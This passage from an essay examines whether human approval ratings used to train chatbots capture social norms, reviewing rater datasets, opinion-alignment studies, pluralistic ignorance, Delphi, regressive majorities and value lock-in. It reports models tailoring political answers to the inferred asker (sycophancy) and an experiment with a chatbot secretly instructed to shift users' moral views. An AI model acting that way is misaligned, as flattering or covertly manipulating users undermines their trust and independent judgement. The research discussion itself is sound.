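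No model won majority support. When US participants chose between the most popular model and three others, they picked it only 45% of the time. A developer who called that model's behaviour "mainstream" would be treating the preference of the largest minority as the norm.

Participants agreed more about some qualities than others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 on average, but value alignment averaged 54, with ratings spread widely on both sides. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied what the same participants wrote about how AI should behave, truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of them asked for. These short texts don't show anyone's full views, but some participants asked for features that others objected to, including human-like behaviour and safety guardrails.

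Meta's Community Alignment dataset goes further in recruiting varied raters. Zhang and colleagues hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and paid them $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. In the first round of each conversation, raters chose among four answers, three of which the model wrote to express different values. Raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. The table compares the dataset with PRISM and with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset.

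| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| People in samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473 (US and UK) | 2,215 (all five countries) |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The last row matters most for identifying norms, because a developer with only one rater per prompt can't tell a widely shared judgement from a personal one. Having ten or more raters lets the developer see whether they agree and whether disagreement follows age or country.

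Community Alignment's creators avoid calling it representative, because they balanced the samples for age, gender and ethnicity but not for education or region. Its raters also reward agreement with the user less than earlier raters did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked whether the mixture of languages explained this and found much the same result in English alone. There, raters chose the more agreeable answer in 16.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 15.7%.

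For a separate study, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 people in the same five countries. These samples also matched each country's population on education and region. Participants responded to everyday prompts by choosing among answers that leaned towards opposite values, a balanced answer and a default answer from Llama, Meta's own model. In every country, people's average choices clustered around the balanced answer, but a substantial share of people leaned clearly in each direction.

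In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) makes the common criticism that developers who aggregate preferences optimise for an "average user" who represents no real person particularly well. On these two dimensions, the average did describe many people. However, a person who chose the traditional answer half the time and the secular answer the other half would also score as balanced, so a moderate average can conceal firm views on particular questions.

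### Whose opinions models express

Researchers can also compare a finished model's answers with opinion polls. Santurkar and colleagues gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They measured how close each model's answers were to those of the whole public and of 60 demographic groups. A score of 1 means that the model gives each option a probability equal to the share of the group that chose it.

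By this measure, all 60 groups were closer to the US public than any of the models was. The next table compares davinci, which OpenAI had only pretrained, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also tuned with human feedback.

| Political group | Closeness of davinci | Closeness of text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
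| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The tuned model was closest to liberals, and Santurkar and colleagues found a similar shift towards educated and wealthy people. But the tuned model was further from every political group, including liberals, than davinci was.

The measure itself is part of the reason. Suppose a group splits 60 to 40 on a question with two options. A model that gives each option equal probability gets a closeness of 0.9, while one that gives the majority's answer 99% of the time gets 0.61. The model with no settled answer scores higher, although the one that reliably follows the majority has a better claim to express the group's norm.

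For most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Its answers closely matched the most common answers among liberals and moderates. This pattern would result if training turned one option's modest lead among raters into near-certainty in the model. The match varied by topic, and on religion the model came closest to conservatives.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All six were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on most of 1,540 Pew questions (57% to 63%, depending on the model). On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, the range was 75% to 82%.

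The models' political lean changed with the person asking. On 500 strongly partisan questions, the models were closer to Democrats 70% to 77% of the time. That fell to 14% to 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85% to 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. When asked to guess which answer a person with no stated identity wanted, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time, and they usually described the person as a researcher, pollster or academic.

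Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that political audits partly measure sycophancy towards an imagined researcher. The large shift in answers for Republican askers supports this. The small shift for Democratic askers is weaker evidence, because the models already answered much like Democrats and their answers could not shift much further. Törnberg and Schimmel also acknowledge that a model's description of its audience may not explain its answers.

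A model can be closer to Democrats and still agree with most Americans, since on some questions most Americans side with Democrats. Zhang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving 21 models the same prompts as YouGov's participants. In English, almost all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expression side, compared with only 41% of people's scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional answers.

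The 41% figure probably understates how typical the models are, because the main analysis excluded every case in which people chose Llama's default answer, the kind a model would ordinarily write. An AI judge also classified the models' answers, and it was right 80% to 91% of the time on the researchers' own examples.

Survey answers point to a different conclusion than choices between chatbot replies. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation in which five GPT models' answers were closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Both findings can be true, because a person with secular values may still want a balanced reply from a chatbot. A model can also be close to a country's average on two broad dimensions while giving answers about assisted dying that most people there disagree with. None of these studies identifies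 a country whose majority the models match on every issue.

### Raters, instructions and pretraining

The most obvious explanation for the lean is that models copy their raters. The groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models in 2023 resembled the InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly young and college-educated. Santurkar and colleagues warn against drawing a firm conclusion, because OpenAI hadn't published who rated answers for its commercial models. One counterexample in their data is a model that AI21 Labs had tuned with human feedback, which still resembled the same groups as untuned models.

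Reward models don't show the same lean either. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) audited seven publicly available reward models with 493 of the Pew questions and found that they were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. The closest income groups were largely the same across models, but the closest education groups varied more, so the education finding is less certain.

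Two features of the audit make it hard to trace this lean to human raters. Elle converted the scores for each option into probabilities, so a reward model that scores all options alike looks similar to groups whose members disagree. At least two of the seven reward models, Starling and Ultra, also learned partly from preferences generated by other AI models.

The evidence about pretraining is stronger because it comes from a controlled experiment. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical ratings, starting from either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They then recorded the score each model gave to every possible one-word reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those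 built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love".

With about 77,000 ratings, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped closing. In a second dataset, roughly 100,000 ratings largely removed the gap, but reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two. Another team's reward models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 ratings, although that team's training method may preserve more of the starting model.

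Two developers could therefore hire the same raters, give them the same instructions and get reward models with different values. Pretraining affects the finished chatbot twice, through the reward model and through the KL penalty, which keeps the chatbot near its starting model. Christian and colleagues tested mostly single words and a few broad kinds of value, so it is unclear how much these differences affect a full answer about phones at dinner.

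None of these studies varied the instructions while keeping the raters, the answers and the starting model fixed, so we can't tell how much of the lean comes from the instructions. Hiring can also make it harder to separate the raters' views from the designers', because contractors chosen for agreeing with a developer's staff might reproduce the designers' views even with minimal instructions.

### What makes a rule a norm

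Even if the raters resemble the society and their choices show what they accept, their private approval may differ from the society's norm. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), defines social norms by people's expectations. On her account, people follow a social norm if they expect most others in their community to follow it and believe most others think they ought to follow it.

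To identify a norm, a researcher has to find out what people do, what they think is right and what they believe others expect, because these can differ. At a dinner table, most guests may check their phones, most may privately think it rude, and most may assume that nobody else minds. A majority for answer B would show only that people think it rude, so the man would get an accurate idea of his in-laws' private opinion but a poor idea of how people behave.

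Psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for cases where most people privately reject a view but wrongly believe that most others hold it. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found an example in Saudi Arabia, where custom gave husbands the final word on whether their wives worked. The researchers brought together groups of young married men from the same neighbourhoods in Riyadh. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters underestimated how many others in their group agreed.

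The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure. Of these men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others, so the mistaken belief had been deterring some men who did not themselves object. Months later, the wives of the informed men were also more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home.

If these men had rated a chatbot's answers, a large majority would have favoured an answer supporting a wife's wish to take a job. Those ratings would have accurately reflected the men's own opinions, but not the rule they thought their neighbours enforced. If the men had instead predicted what most people would accept, the chatbot would have learned that perceived rule and repeated their misunderstanding of one another. Bursztyn and colleagues discovered the difference because they asked the men both what they thought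 and what they believed others thought.

Raters who see earlier votes can also unintentionally adopt other people's opinions. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly selected some of about 100,000 new comments on a news website and gave each one a fake upvote or downvote. A fake upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect, because later readers corrected them. The herding appeared in discussions of politics, business and culture, but not economics or general news.

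Raters who work alone aren't swayed by earlier votes. But Kirk and colleagues point out that new feedback is expensive to collect, which tempts developers to take preferences from sites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow, where users can see how others have voted. A high score there could reflect a few early votes that happened to be favorable rather than a norm.

Visible votes carry some information about what others approve of, which private ratings lack. But each vote affects the next, so a developer can't tell readers' own opinions of a comment from their copying of earlier votes. Collecting private ratings and asking a separate question about other people's views would keep raters' own opinions distinct from their beliefs about what others approve of.

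### Predicting a norm and adopting it

Delphi was the most direct attempt to teach a machine norms from crowd judgements. In *Delphi: Towards Machine Ethics and Norms*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. Its verdicts could change with context. For example, killing a bear was classed as wrong, but killing one to save a child was classed as acceptable. Human checkers agreed with 92.1% of Delphi's verdicts, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3 given no examples.

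Delphi's results are good evidence that a model can learn to predict crowd judgements. They are weaker evidence about a whole society, because crowd workers both supplied the training judgements and checked the model's answers. Delphi also failed outside the situations those workers had judged. After the researchers put it online, users got it to approve of genocide, which practically no society would accept, by adding that it would make everybody happy.

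Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that Delphi's data describe what some people thought of short texts, but Delphi gives users verdicts on what is right. They add that averaging people's judgments tends to reproduce the majority's views, and that a fixed model can't keep up as a society revises its norms through argument.

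This objection applies more to Delphi's verdicts than to its predictions. Its 92.1% agreement with crowd workers would have supported a claim that most of them would call an act rude. But Delphi's answers simply called the act rude, which presented the workers' judgement as Delphi's own.

Newer models predict everyday norms well without Delphi's special training. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, had models predict how appropriate people find 555 everyday scenarios. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average human judgement than any individual participant. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of participants and GPT-5 better than 97.8%.

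Beating individuals is less impressive than it sounds, because an average smooths out the quirks in any one person's judgement. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, so a developer can't catch those by asking a second model. And the result doesn't show that approval ratings taught the models these norms. The models could have learned them in pretraining, from the many stories, complaints and advice columns that discuss manners.

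Predictions may be worse where norms are changing. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on ten measures from the World Values Survey in 40 countries. The models were better at placing countries by their recent values than at tracking how those values had changed. A model with this weakness could give a Saudi couple an accurate picture of a country's opinions on one date but a poor idea of how those opinions were changing.

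A model's default answers can lean away from norms it has already learned. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports that naming a country in the prompt brought later GPT models closer to the values of 71% to 81% of countries, although the Western lean never disappeared entirely. Zhang and colleagues likewise got traditional answers from a model by asking for diverse values.

A developer can test a model's knowledge of norms by asking it what most Brazilians think about phones at the table. Finding out which norm its advice follows requires looking at what it tells a Brazilian user who hasn't mentioned norms. A high score on the first test doesn't guarantee a good result on the second. Approval training mostly affects the second, because it changes which of its possible answers a model usually gives.

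A developer may want a model to know social norms without having to conform to them. *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback*, an informal forum post by a self-described non-expert, suggests rewarding models for pointing out when a view is unusual or disputed, without penalising them for helping someone explore it. Its author fears that training on social feedback would otherwise teach a model to treat a belief as true because many people hold it. The proposal is untested, but it would let a chatbot tell a guest that his in-laws may object to his phone while leaving the decision to him.

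### When approval is good evidence of a norm

Approval is most informative about everyday etiquette within one culture. People see each other use phones at dinner and learn from remarks and looks what others think of it, so their own opinions are unlikely to differ much from what they believe others think. Suppose the raters come from the same country as the user, see answers that take both sides, and choose B by a large majority in every age group. The developer then has good reason to think there is a norm against phones at the table, and could confirm it by briefly asking the raters what other people would say.

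The same ratings are much less useful when the user lives elsewhere. A pool of raters from five countries might favour B because two of those countries have a strict rule, and a user in a third would get advice based on other countries' manners. Splitting the ratings by country would reveal this, if each country had enough raters for each question.

Recruiting a more representative group of raters may only measure more precisely how people disagree about assisted dying. If 55% of a representative sample supports a legal right to it, society still has no shared norm on the question, because the other 45% neither accept the majority's view nor expect to live by it.

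Even a larger majority doesn't prove that a norm is mainstream when people hide their opinions. In Riyadh, 87% of men approved of women working, but many still held back because they thought their neighbours did not. A developer could reasonably mistake that level of approval for proof of a mainstream norm.

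## When the majority's preferences are regressive

A model could learn a regressive preference even if its developer solves the problems described so far, so that the raters resemble their society and answer honestly, and the score follows the majority view. A regressive preference denies some people equal standing or freedom, and its holders would find it hard to defend with full information and fair consideration.

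The argument for taking this risk seriously has four premises:

1. Past majorities held moral views that people later rejected for good reasons.
2. The present is unlikely to be an exception.
3. Training on aggregated approval passes the majority's present views on to the model.
4. A widely used model may then slow the correction of those views.

If all four claims are true, approval training could make a moral mistake last longer. History strongly supports the claim about past majorities, but the claim about slowing correction rests mostly on theory and simulation.

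### Majorities in the past and present

American opinion on interracial marriage is an unusually well documented example. When the polling company Gallup first asked about it in 1958, 4% of Americans approved of marriages between Black and white people and 94% disapproved, according to *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages* (Carroll, 2007). The Supreme Court legalised such marriages nationwide in Loving v. Virginia in 1967, but a year later only 20% of the public approved. Approval did not reach a majority until 1997, and it stood at 94% in 2021, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021). Changes in the wording of Gallup's question can't plausibly explain a rise of 90 points.

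A change of opinion doesn't prove that the earlier opinion was wrong, because people also change their minds through fashion or social pressure. But there were good reasons to change views on interracial marriage. Opponents often relied on false beliefs about race and biology, and they wanted to stop adults from making a choice that harmed no one else. They also gave little weight to the people whose freedom was at stake. Gallup has no separate figure for Black Americans in 1958, but in 1968, 56% of them approved of interracial marriage, compared with 17% of white Americans.

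People today probably still make such mistakes. The philosopher Evan Williams argued in 2015 that almost every past society did something seriously wrong without recognising it, and that there are many different ways to go wrong. A society with a 95% chance of being right on each of 20 independent moral questions has only a 36% chance of being right on all of them.

Current surveys support the same conclusion, whichever view is correct. Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026) covers 25 countries. The share of adults who called homosexuality morally unacceptable was 5% in Germany and Sweden, 39% in the United States, 59% in India, 80% in Kenya and Turkey, 93% in Indonesia and 96% in Nigeria. If the question has one right answer, at least one of these majorities is wrong today. Holding that each majority is right for its own society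 would mean that the American majority of 1958 was also right for its time.

Opinion doesn't always become more tolerant, either. The share of South Africans who called homosexuality unacceptable fell from 62% in 2013 to 49% in the new survey, according to MambaOnline's *Almost Half of South Africans Believe Homosexuality Is Morally Wrong* (2026). Over roughly the same period, the share of Kenyans who considered divorce wrong fell from 59% to 30%, but the share of Indians who did rose from 53% to 65%.

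Some philosophers see this record as a reason to doubt the common assumption that AI should follow human preferences. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) write that following them "could just as easily cause catastrophe as prevent it". They think the right target may depend on how much a system can affect. A personal assistant whose actions affect only its owner can follow the owner's wishes, but a system that could shape everyone's future shouldn't depend on one person's wishes.

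### What a chatbot would have advised in 1958

Suppose RLHF had existed in 1958 and a developer had hired a representative sample of Americans to rate a chatbot's answers. A white woman and a Black man ask the chatbot whether they should marry. Answer A says the decision is theirs and helps them plan. Answer B advises them to end the engagement.

Suppose that raters who approved of interracial marriage picked A, those who disapproved picked B, and those with no opinion skipped the question. The table applies the formula for an ideally tuned model to Gallup's figures. The model starts with no preference between A and B, and λ is the weight of the KL penalty.

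| Year | Approve | Disapprove | Tuned model gives B, λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 4% | 94% | 96% | more than 99.9% |
| 1968 | 20% | 73% | 78% | more than 99.9% |
| 1978 | 36% | 54% | 60% | 98% |
| 1983 | 43% | 50% | 54% | 82% |
| 1991 | 48% | 42% | 47% | 21% |
| 1997 | 64% | 27% | 30% | less than 0.1% |

With a light penalty, the growth in support between 1958 and 1978 would have barely changed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot would then have reversed its position within about a decade, as approval caught up with disapproval. A developer who used only Black raters in 1968 would have got the opposite result from the same method. Among Black respondents with an opinion, 63% approved, so the model would give A more than 99% of the time at λ = 0.1.

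Real raters might not have been so harsh. Someone who disapproved of interracial marriage could still have preferred a courteous answer that left the decision to the couple. The developer could also have instructed raters to ignore their own views on marriage. But a model trained to predict text from the books and newspapers of 1958 would probably have favoured B before anyone rated its answers.

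The couple also needed to know some unwelcome facts, including that marriage between Black and white people was still illegal in many states and that they might face hostility. A chatbot can tell them this without adding that the public is right. B is flawed because it treats other people's disapproval as a reason to obey it.

The outcome is less certain if the same experiment uses a representative world sample today. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is attracted to other men and asks whether that is wrong, and a rater must choose between an accepting answer and a condemning one. If the developer recruited equal numbers of people from each of Pew's 25 countries, about 35% of the raters would consider homosexuality unacceptable. With λ = 0.1, a model trained on that split would condemn the man about once in 500 answers. This assumes that everyone else would pick the accepting answer,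 including people who told Pew that homosexuality isn't a moral issue.

If the developer instead recruited raters in proportion to each country's population, the share would be about half, because India alone accounts for around two fifths of the 25 countries' combined population. A few percentage points would then change the model's answer. It would condemn the man 31% of the time if 48% of raters held that view, and 69% of the time if 52% did. Adding China, which the survey didn't cover, could produce a majority on either side. Both samples have some claim to represent the world, so the choice between counting countries equally and counting people equally could decide the model's answer about homosexuality.

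Training a separate model for each country would avoid that choice, but it could be worse for minorities. A model that followed the majority in Nigeria would condemn nearly every gay user there, and those users may have few people they can safely ask instead.

Today's models don't reflect such a world sample. Their default answers lean secular, as the evidence on mainstream norms showed, and *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of them gave more weight to care and fairness, relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity, than Americans do. So a more representative rater pool could in principle make a model less tolerant.

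### Which preferences should count

Political philosophers worked on this problem long before AI, because democracy and utilitarianism also raise the question of whether every preference deserves weight. Their proposals differ on how to treat the same rating, such as one from a white rater in 1958 who picks answer B, which tells the couple to separate.

John Stuart Mill warned in 1859 that a majority can oppress people without passing any law. In *On Liberty*, he called for protection against "the tyranny of the prevailing opinion and feeling", which he thought left people fewer means of escape than many kinds of political oppression. He held that society may restrict someone's liberty only to prevent harm to others. The rater expresses disapproval but describes no such harm, so Mill would not accept the rating as a reason to stop the couple from marrying.

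However, Mill wouldn't silence the rater. He thought people were free to argue with someone whose choices they disliked, and giving advice isn't the same as using force. His defence of free discussion applies more directly to the chatbot. He held that a society should hear an opinion even if only one person holds it, because it may be true. By that reasoning, the developer's mistake is training the chatbot to almost never give answer A, whatever the raters' motives were.

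Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, offered a more precise rule in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He separated personal preferences, about what someone gets or does themselves, from external preferences, about what other people should get or do. The couple's wish to marry is personal, while the rater's wish that they separate is external. Dworkin argued that counting external preferences in a utilitarian calculation doesn't treat people as equals, because the couple's chance of getting what they want then depends on whether others respect them.

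This rule discards the rating whether the rater was hateful or kind. It also discards the ratings of the 4% who approved, since those raters were also expressing a view about how other people should live. Only the couple's own preference remains, so the chatbot would give them answer A.

If developers applied Dworkin's rule strictly, though, they would have very little data left. Paid raters nearly always judge answers meant for somebody else, so most of their preferences are external in his sense. The rule makes more sense when raters have authority, in Coyne's terms, and their ratings count as votes. It gives no reason to discard a rating that serves as evidence, such as one from a rater who rejects an answer because it misstates Virginia's marriage law.

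The economist John Harsanyi's essay *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, included in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), proposes two corrections to people's preferences. The first replaces what people say they want with what they would want if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. The second excludes antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Harsanyi thought that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, which doesn't oblige anyone to help one person hurt another.

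Harsanyi's treatment of the rating therefore depends on the rater's motive. If the rater chose B out of contempt for Black people, he would exclude the rating. If the rater believed that the couple's children would be unhealthy, he would correct the error and count whatever preference remained. If the rater feared that a mob would attack the couple, he would probably keep the rating. A developer can't apply this test to ordinary approval data, because all three raters would have chosen B.

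Ng, another economist, would exclude more. He argues that social evaluation should ignore a person's concern for the welfare of others, whether kind or malicious, when it doesn't affect that person's own happiness. That would exclude the rating even if the rater was sincerely worried about a mob. The danger from the mob would still count as a threat to the couple's welfare.

These proposals protect people from others' preferences, but people's own preferences can also adapt to their circumstances. They may stop wanting what society denies them, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster analysed these adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The idea has little bearing on the white rater, who has given nothing up, but it could apply to a Black rater who picks B after a lifetime of seeing what happened to people who crossed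 racial lines.

In Gallup's 1968 poll, 33% of Black respondents disapproved of interracial marriage, and by 2007, 10% did. Adaptation could explain part of that change, but Gallup didn't ask for reasons. Some Black respondents may have disapproved out of prudence or loyalty to their community. A developer who discarded their ratings as adaptive would be telling people who already had little say that they didn't know their own minds. Asking them again when they had more freedom would be more respectful, but the model would have to answer users in the meantime.

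None of these tests would remove every regressive view. Harsanyi's would keep the view of a rater who believes that interracial marriage harms society, provided the rater feels no malice and has the facts more or less right. Dworkin's rule would exclude that preference, but it would also exclude unselfish preferences that many people consider the best thing about public opinion, such as wanting poor children to have better schools.

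### Whether a model would slow correction

The last premise is about influence over time. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) warns that training a model on any fixed choice of morality "freezes a contingent moral snapshot as if it were universal". Such a model would give outdated advice, but it would hold society back only if people adopted its views and the next model learned those views from them. Researchers call the result value lock-in, in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and the alternatives fade.

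The first step has some experimental support. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to change their ratings. For acts they had judged harshly, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. For acts they had judged mildly, it rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings barely changed for acts discussed with a neutral chatbot.

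The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Their neutral condition can't rule it out by itself, because its average combined high and low ratings, which would drift in opposite directions and cancel out. The experiment also tested a chatbot that was trying to persuade people, not one giving its usual advice. And because the conversations changed people's views, the experiment is evidence of influence rather than entrenchment; an equally persuasive chatbot could have talked Americans out of a prejudice in 1958.

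Two projects led by Tianyi Qiu examined the full loop in which people and models learn from each other. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model could keep up with moral change or even anticipate it. They tuned language models on text from each century from the 13th to the 21st and used them as stand-ins for the people of each period. They then trained another model on the stand-ins' preferences, using RLHF or direct preference optimization.

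The learning model had three tasks: to follow values as they changed, to predict the values of later centuries, and to interact with stand-ins for people that also learned from its answers. The third task comes closest to lock-in. The developer's simplest option is to collect new preferences in each period and retrain the model. A more ambitious option is to project past changes in preferences into the future and train on the projection.

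Projecting a trend in opinion only helps if the trend is an improvement. In Gallup's polls, approval of interracial marriage rose by 16 points between 1958 and 1968. A developer who extended that line in 1968 would have expected majority approval by about 1987. Approval was still 48% in 1991, so the forecast would have been several years early but right about the direction. A developer who did the same with Indian opinion on divorce would expect disapproval to keep rising, and would train the model to be stricter.

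*ProgressGym* has the same weakness, since it measures progress by closeness to the values of later centuries. In the experiments, neither retraining nor projection was consistently better, and Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. They acknowledge that their stand-ins had limited success in reproducing historical trends in values, and the texts were overwhelmingly in English. The published scores compare training methods only with one another, so they don't show whether any method slowed moral change compared with a history without AI.

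The later project is more directly about entrenchment. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, proved a theorem about one AI and a group of users who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. In each round, users receive some new evidence and hear the AI's estimate, which combines what all of them believed before. The users treat that estimate as independent evidence. But it partly repeats what they told the AI, so they count their own earlier evidence twice. The group is certain to settle on a false value if

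(N − 1) × a × b > 1

where N is the number of users plus the AI, a is the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and b is the weight each user gives the AI's. The left-hand side is the factor by which old evidence gains weight each time it travels from the users to the AI and back. When the factor is above 1, early mistakes gain weight exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the new evidence never catches up. When it is below 1, old evidence fades and the group finds the truth. With 100 users, it is enough for a and b both to be slightly above 0.1.

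The condition may be harder to meet than it looks, because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people may give each other's views much less weight in a larger group. Their model also leaves out fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge. It applies to moral opinion only if moral questions have true answers and people learn about them in roughly the way they estimate a quantity.

The researchers also simulated the process with 100 agents and one trusted adviser, all run by the same small language model, GPT-4.1 nano. The agents' starting views came from a Reddit debating forum and covered four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the adviser summarised everyone's views and the agents reconsidered their own. Over 200 rounds, opinions on each topic clustered near one end of the scale. This shows that the mechanism can work between language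 models, but it isn't evidence about people, because the agents received no new evidence from the world, were told how much to trust the adviser, and shared whatever biases the underlying model has.

Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on ideas about morality, politics and religion. Over the year, this variety declined among people using GPT-4 but increased among people using GPT-3.5.

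Qiu and colleagues also examined what happened when OpenAI's models were updated, reasoning that each new version had learned from more recent human data. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three updates they could study. When they followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for other changes, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

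Even a clear result would leave a gap in the argument. What people type to a chatbot depends on the task they need help with, so it only indirectly shows what they believe. A loss of variety also doesn't show whether the view becoming more common is good or bad. American opinion on interracial marriage was about as uniform in 1958, when 94% disapproved, as in 2021, when 94% approved.

The history of that change also counts against the entrenchment premise. In 1958, opponents of interracial marriage had the law on their side in many states, and most parents, neighbours and fellow churchgoers agreed with them, yet opinion still changed. To entrench a view more firmly, an AI model would probably need an advantage that law and social pressure lacked, such as talking to nearly everyone, in private, with a reputation for neutrality. Competing models would weaken that advantage if they had different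 values, but not if they were all trained on the same kind of majority approval.

### Who decides what is regressive

A developer who wants to keep regressive preferences out of a model needs a moral standard to recognise them. In 1958, a confident developer might well have treated the 4% who approved of interracial marriage as the ones with the harmful preference. Dale and Saad show how hard this problem is to escape. A developer could tell an AI to follow whatever moral theory is true, but choosing that instruction is itself a moral judgement, and any general doubt about human values applies to that judgement too.

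The argument holds despite this objection, because majorities in different countries contradict each other, so some must be wrong. But a developer can't tell from the argument which ones, and needs some account of better judgement to do so.

Expert opinion is the obvious alternative to majority opinion, but experts have also been wrong. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so a chatbot trained in the 1960s on ratings from psychiatrists instead of ordinary people might have told gay users they were ill. In 1883, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an Alabama law that punished unmarried couples more severely for living together if they were interracial. It did not protect interracial marriage until 1967. *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback* makes a similar point about politics: popularity is a poor test of what is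 right, but dictators have done little better.

One strength of representative ratings is that they include people whom the powerful leave out and who may be missing from a panel of experts. In 1968, Black Americans approved of interracial marriage at more than three times the rate of white Americans, but a small professional panel at the time might have had no Black members. Ordinary people's ratings can also expose a prejudice that a company's staff share and don't notice.

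Filtering the ratings would give power to whoever designs the filter. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, criticises Harsanyi for excluding choices that people make rashly or in strong excitement, and calls the resulting theory internally inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. The same worry applies to ratings, since a company could label its critics' preferences malicious, and a government that opposes homosexuality could order developers to discard accepting ratings as antisocial. If raters' verdicts count only when the company approves of them, the raters are once again, in Coyne's terms, extending the company's judgement.

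Some filters leave less room for abuse than others. A rule like Dworkin's, which depends only on whose life a preference is about, would be easier for outsiders to check than one that requires a guess about motives. But using unfiltered ratings isn't neutral either, because the developer is still choosing to let the majority decide how the chatbot treats a minority.

The most practical reply to the argument is that a developer can collect new ratings every year and train a new model on them. If opinion improved, approval training would then correct itself in a way that a fixed set of rules might not. With Gallup's respondents as raters, a chatbot would have supported interracial couples most of the time by 1991 and almost always by 1997. Regular retraining would also weaken the objection that ratings freeze opinion at one moment, though the developer would have to distinguish a real change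 in moral views from noise.

But a model retrained on majority opinion can change its advice only after the majority has changed its mind. The couple who asked in 1958 would have had to wait more than 30 years for a different answer. If people had relied on the chatbot, the majority might have taken even longer to change its mind, because hardly anyone who asked would have heard the case for answer A.

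## Enlightened values and whether ratings can reach them

Enlightened values are the ones people would hold if they were fully informed, had reflected at length and had heard from everyone affected. No rater meets all these conditions, so a developer who claims that ratings reflect enlightened values is predicting what raters would think if they did.

Suppose a woman promised her father that he would never have to live in a care home. He now has dementia and has twice left the gas on. She asks a chatbot whether she may break the promise. Answer A says she should keep it and pay for more help at home. Answer B says she may break it and suggests that she and her father visit some care homes together. Of 100 raters, 70 choose A.

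### What counts as better judgement

Philosophers disagree about what would improve the raters' judgement, and their answers give the 70 votes different meanings.

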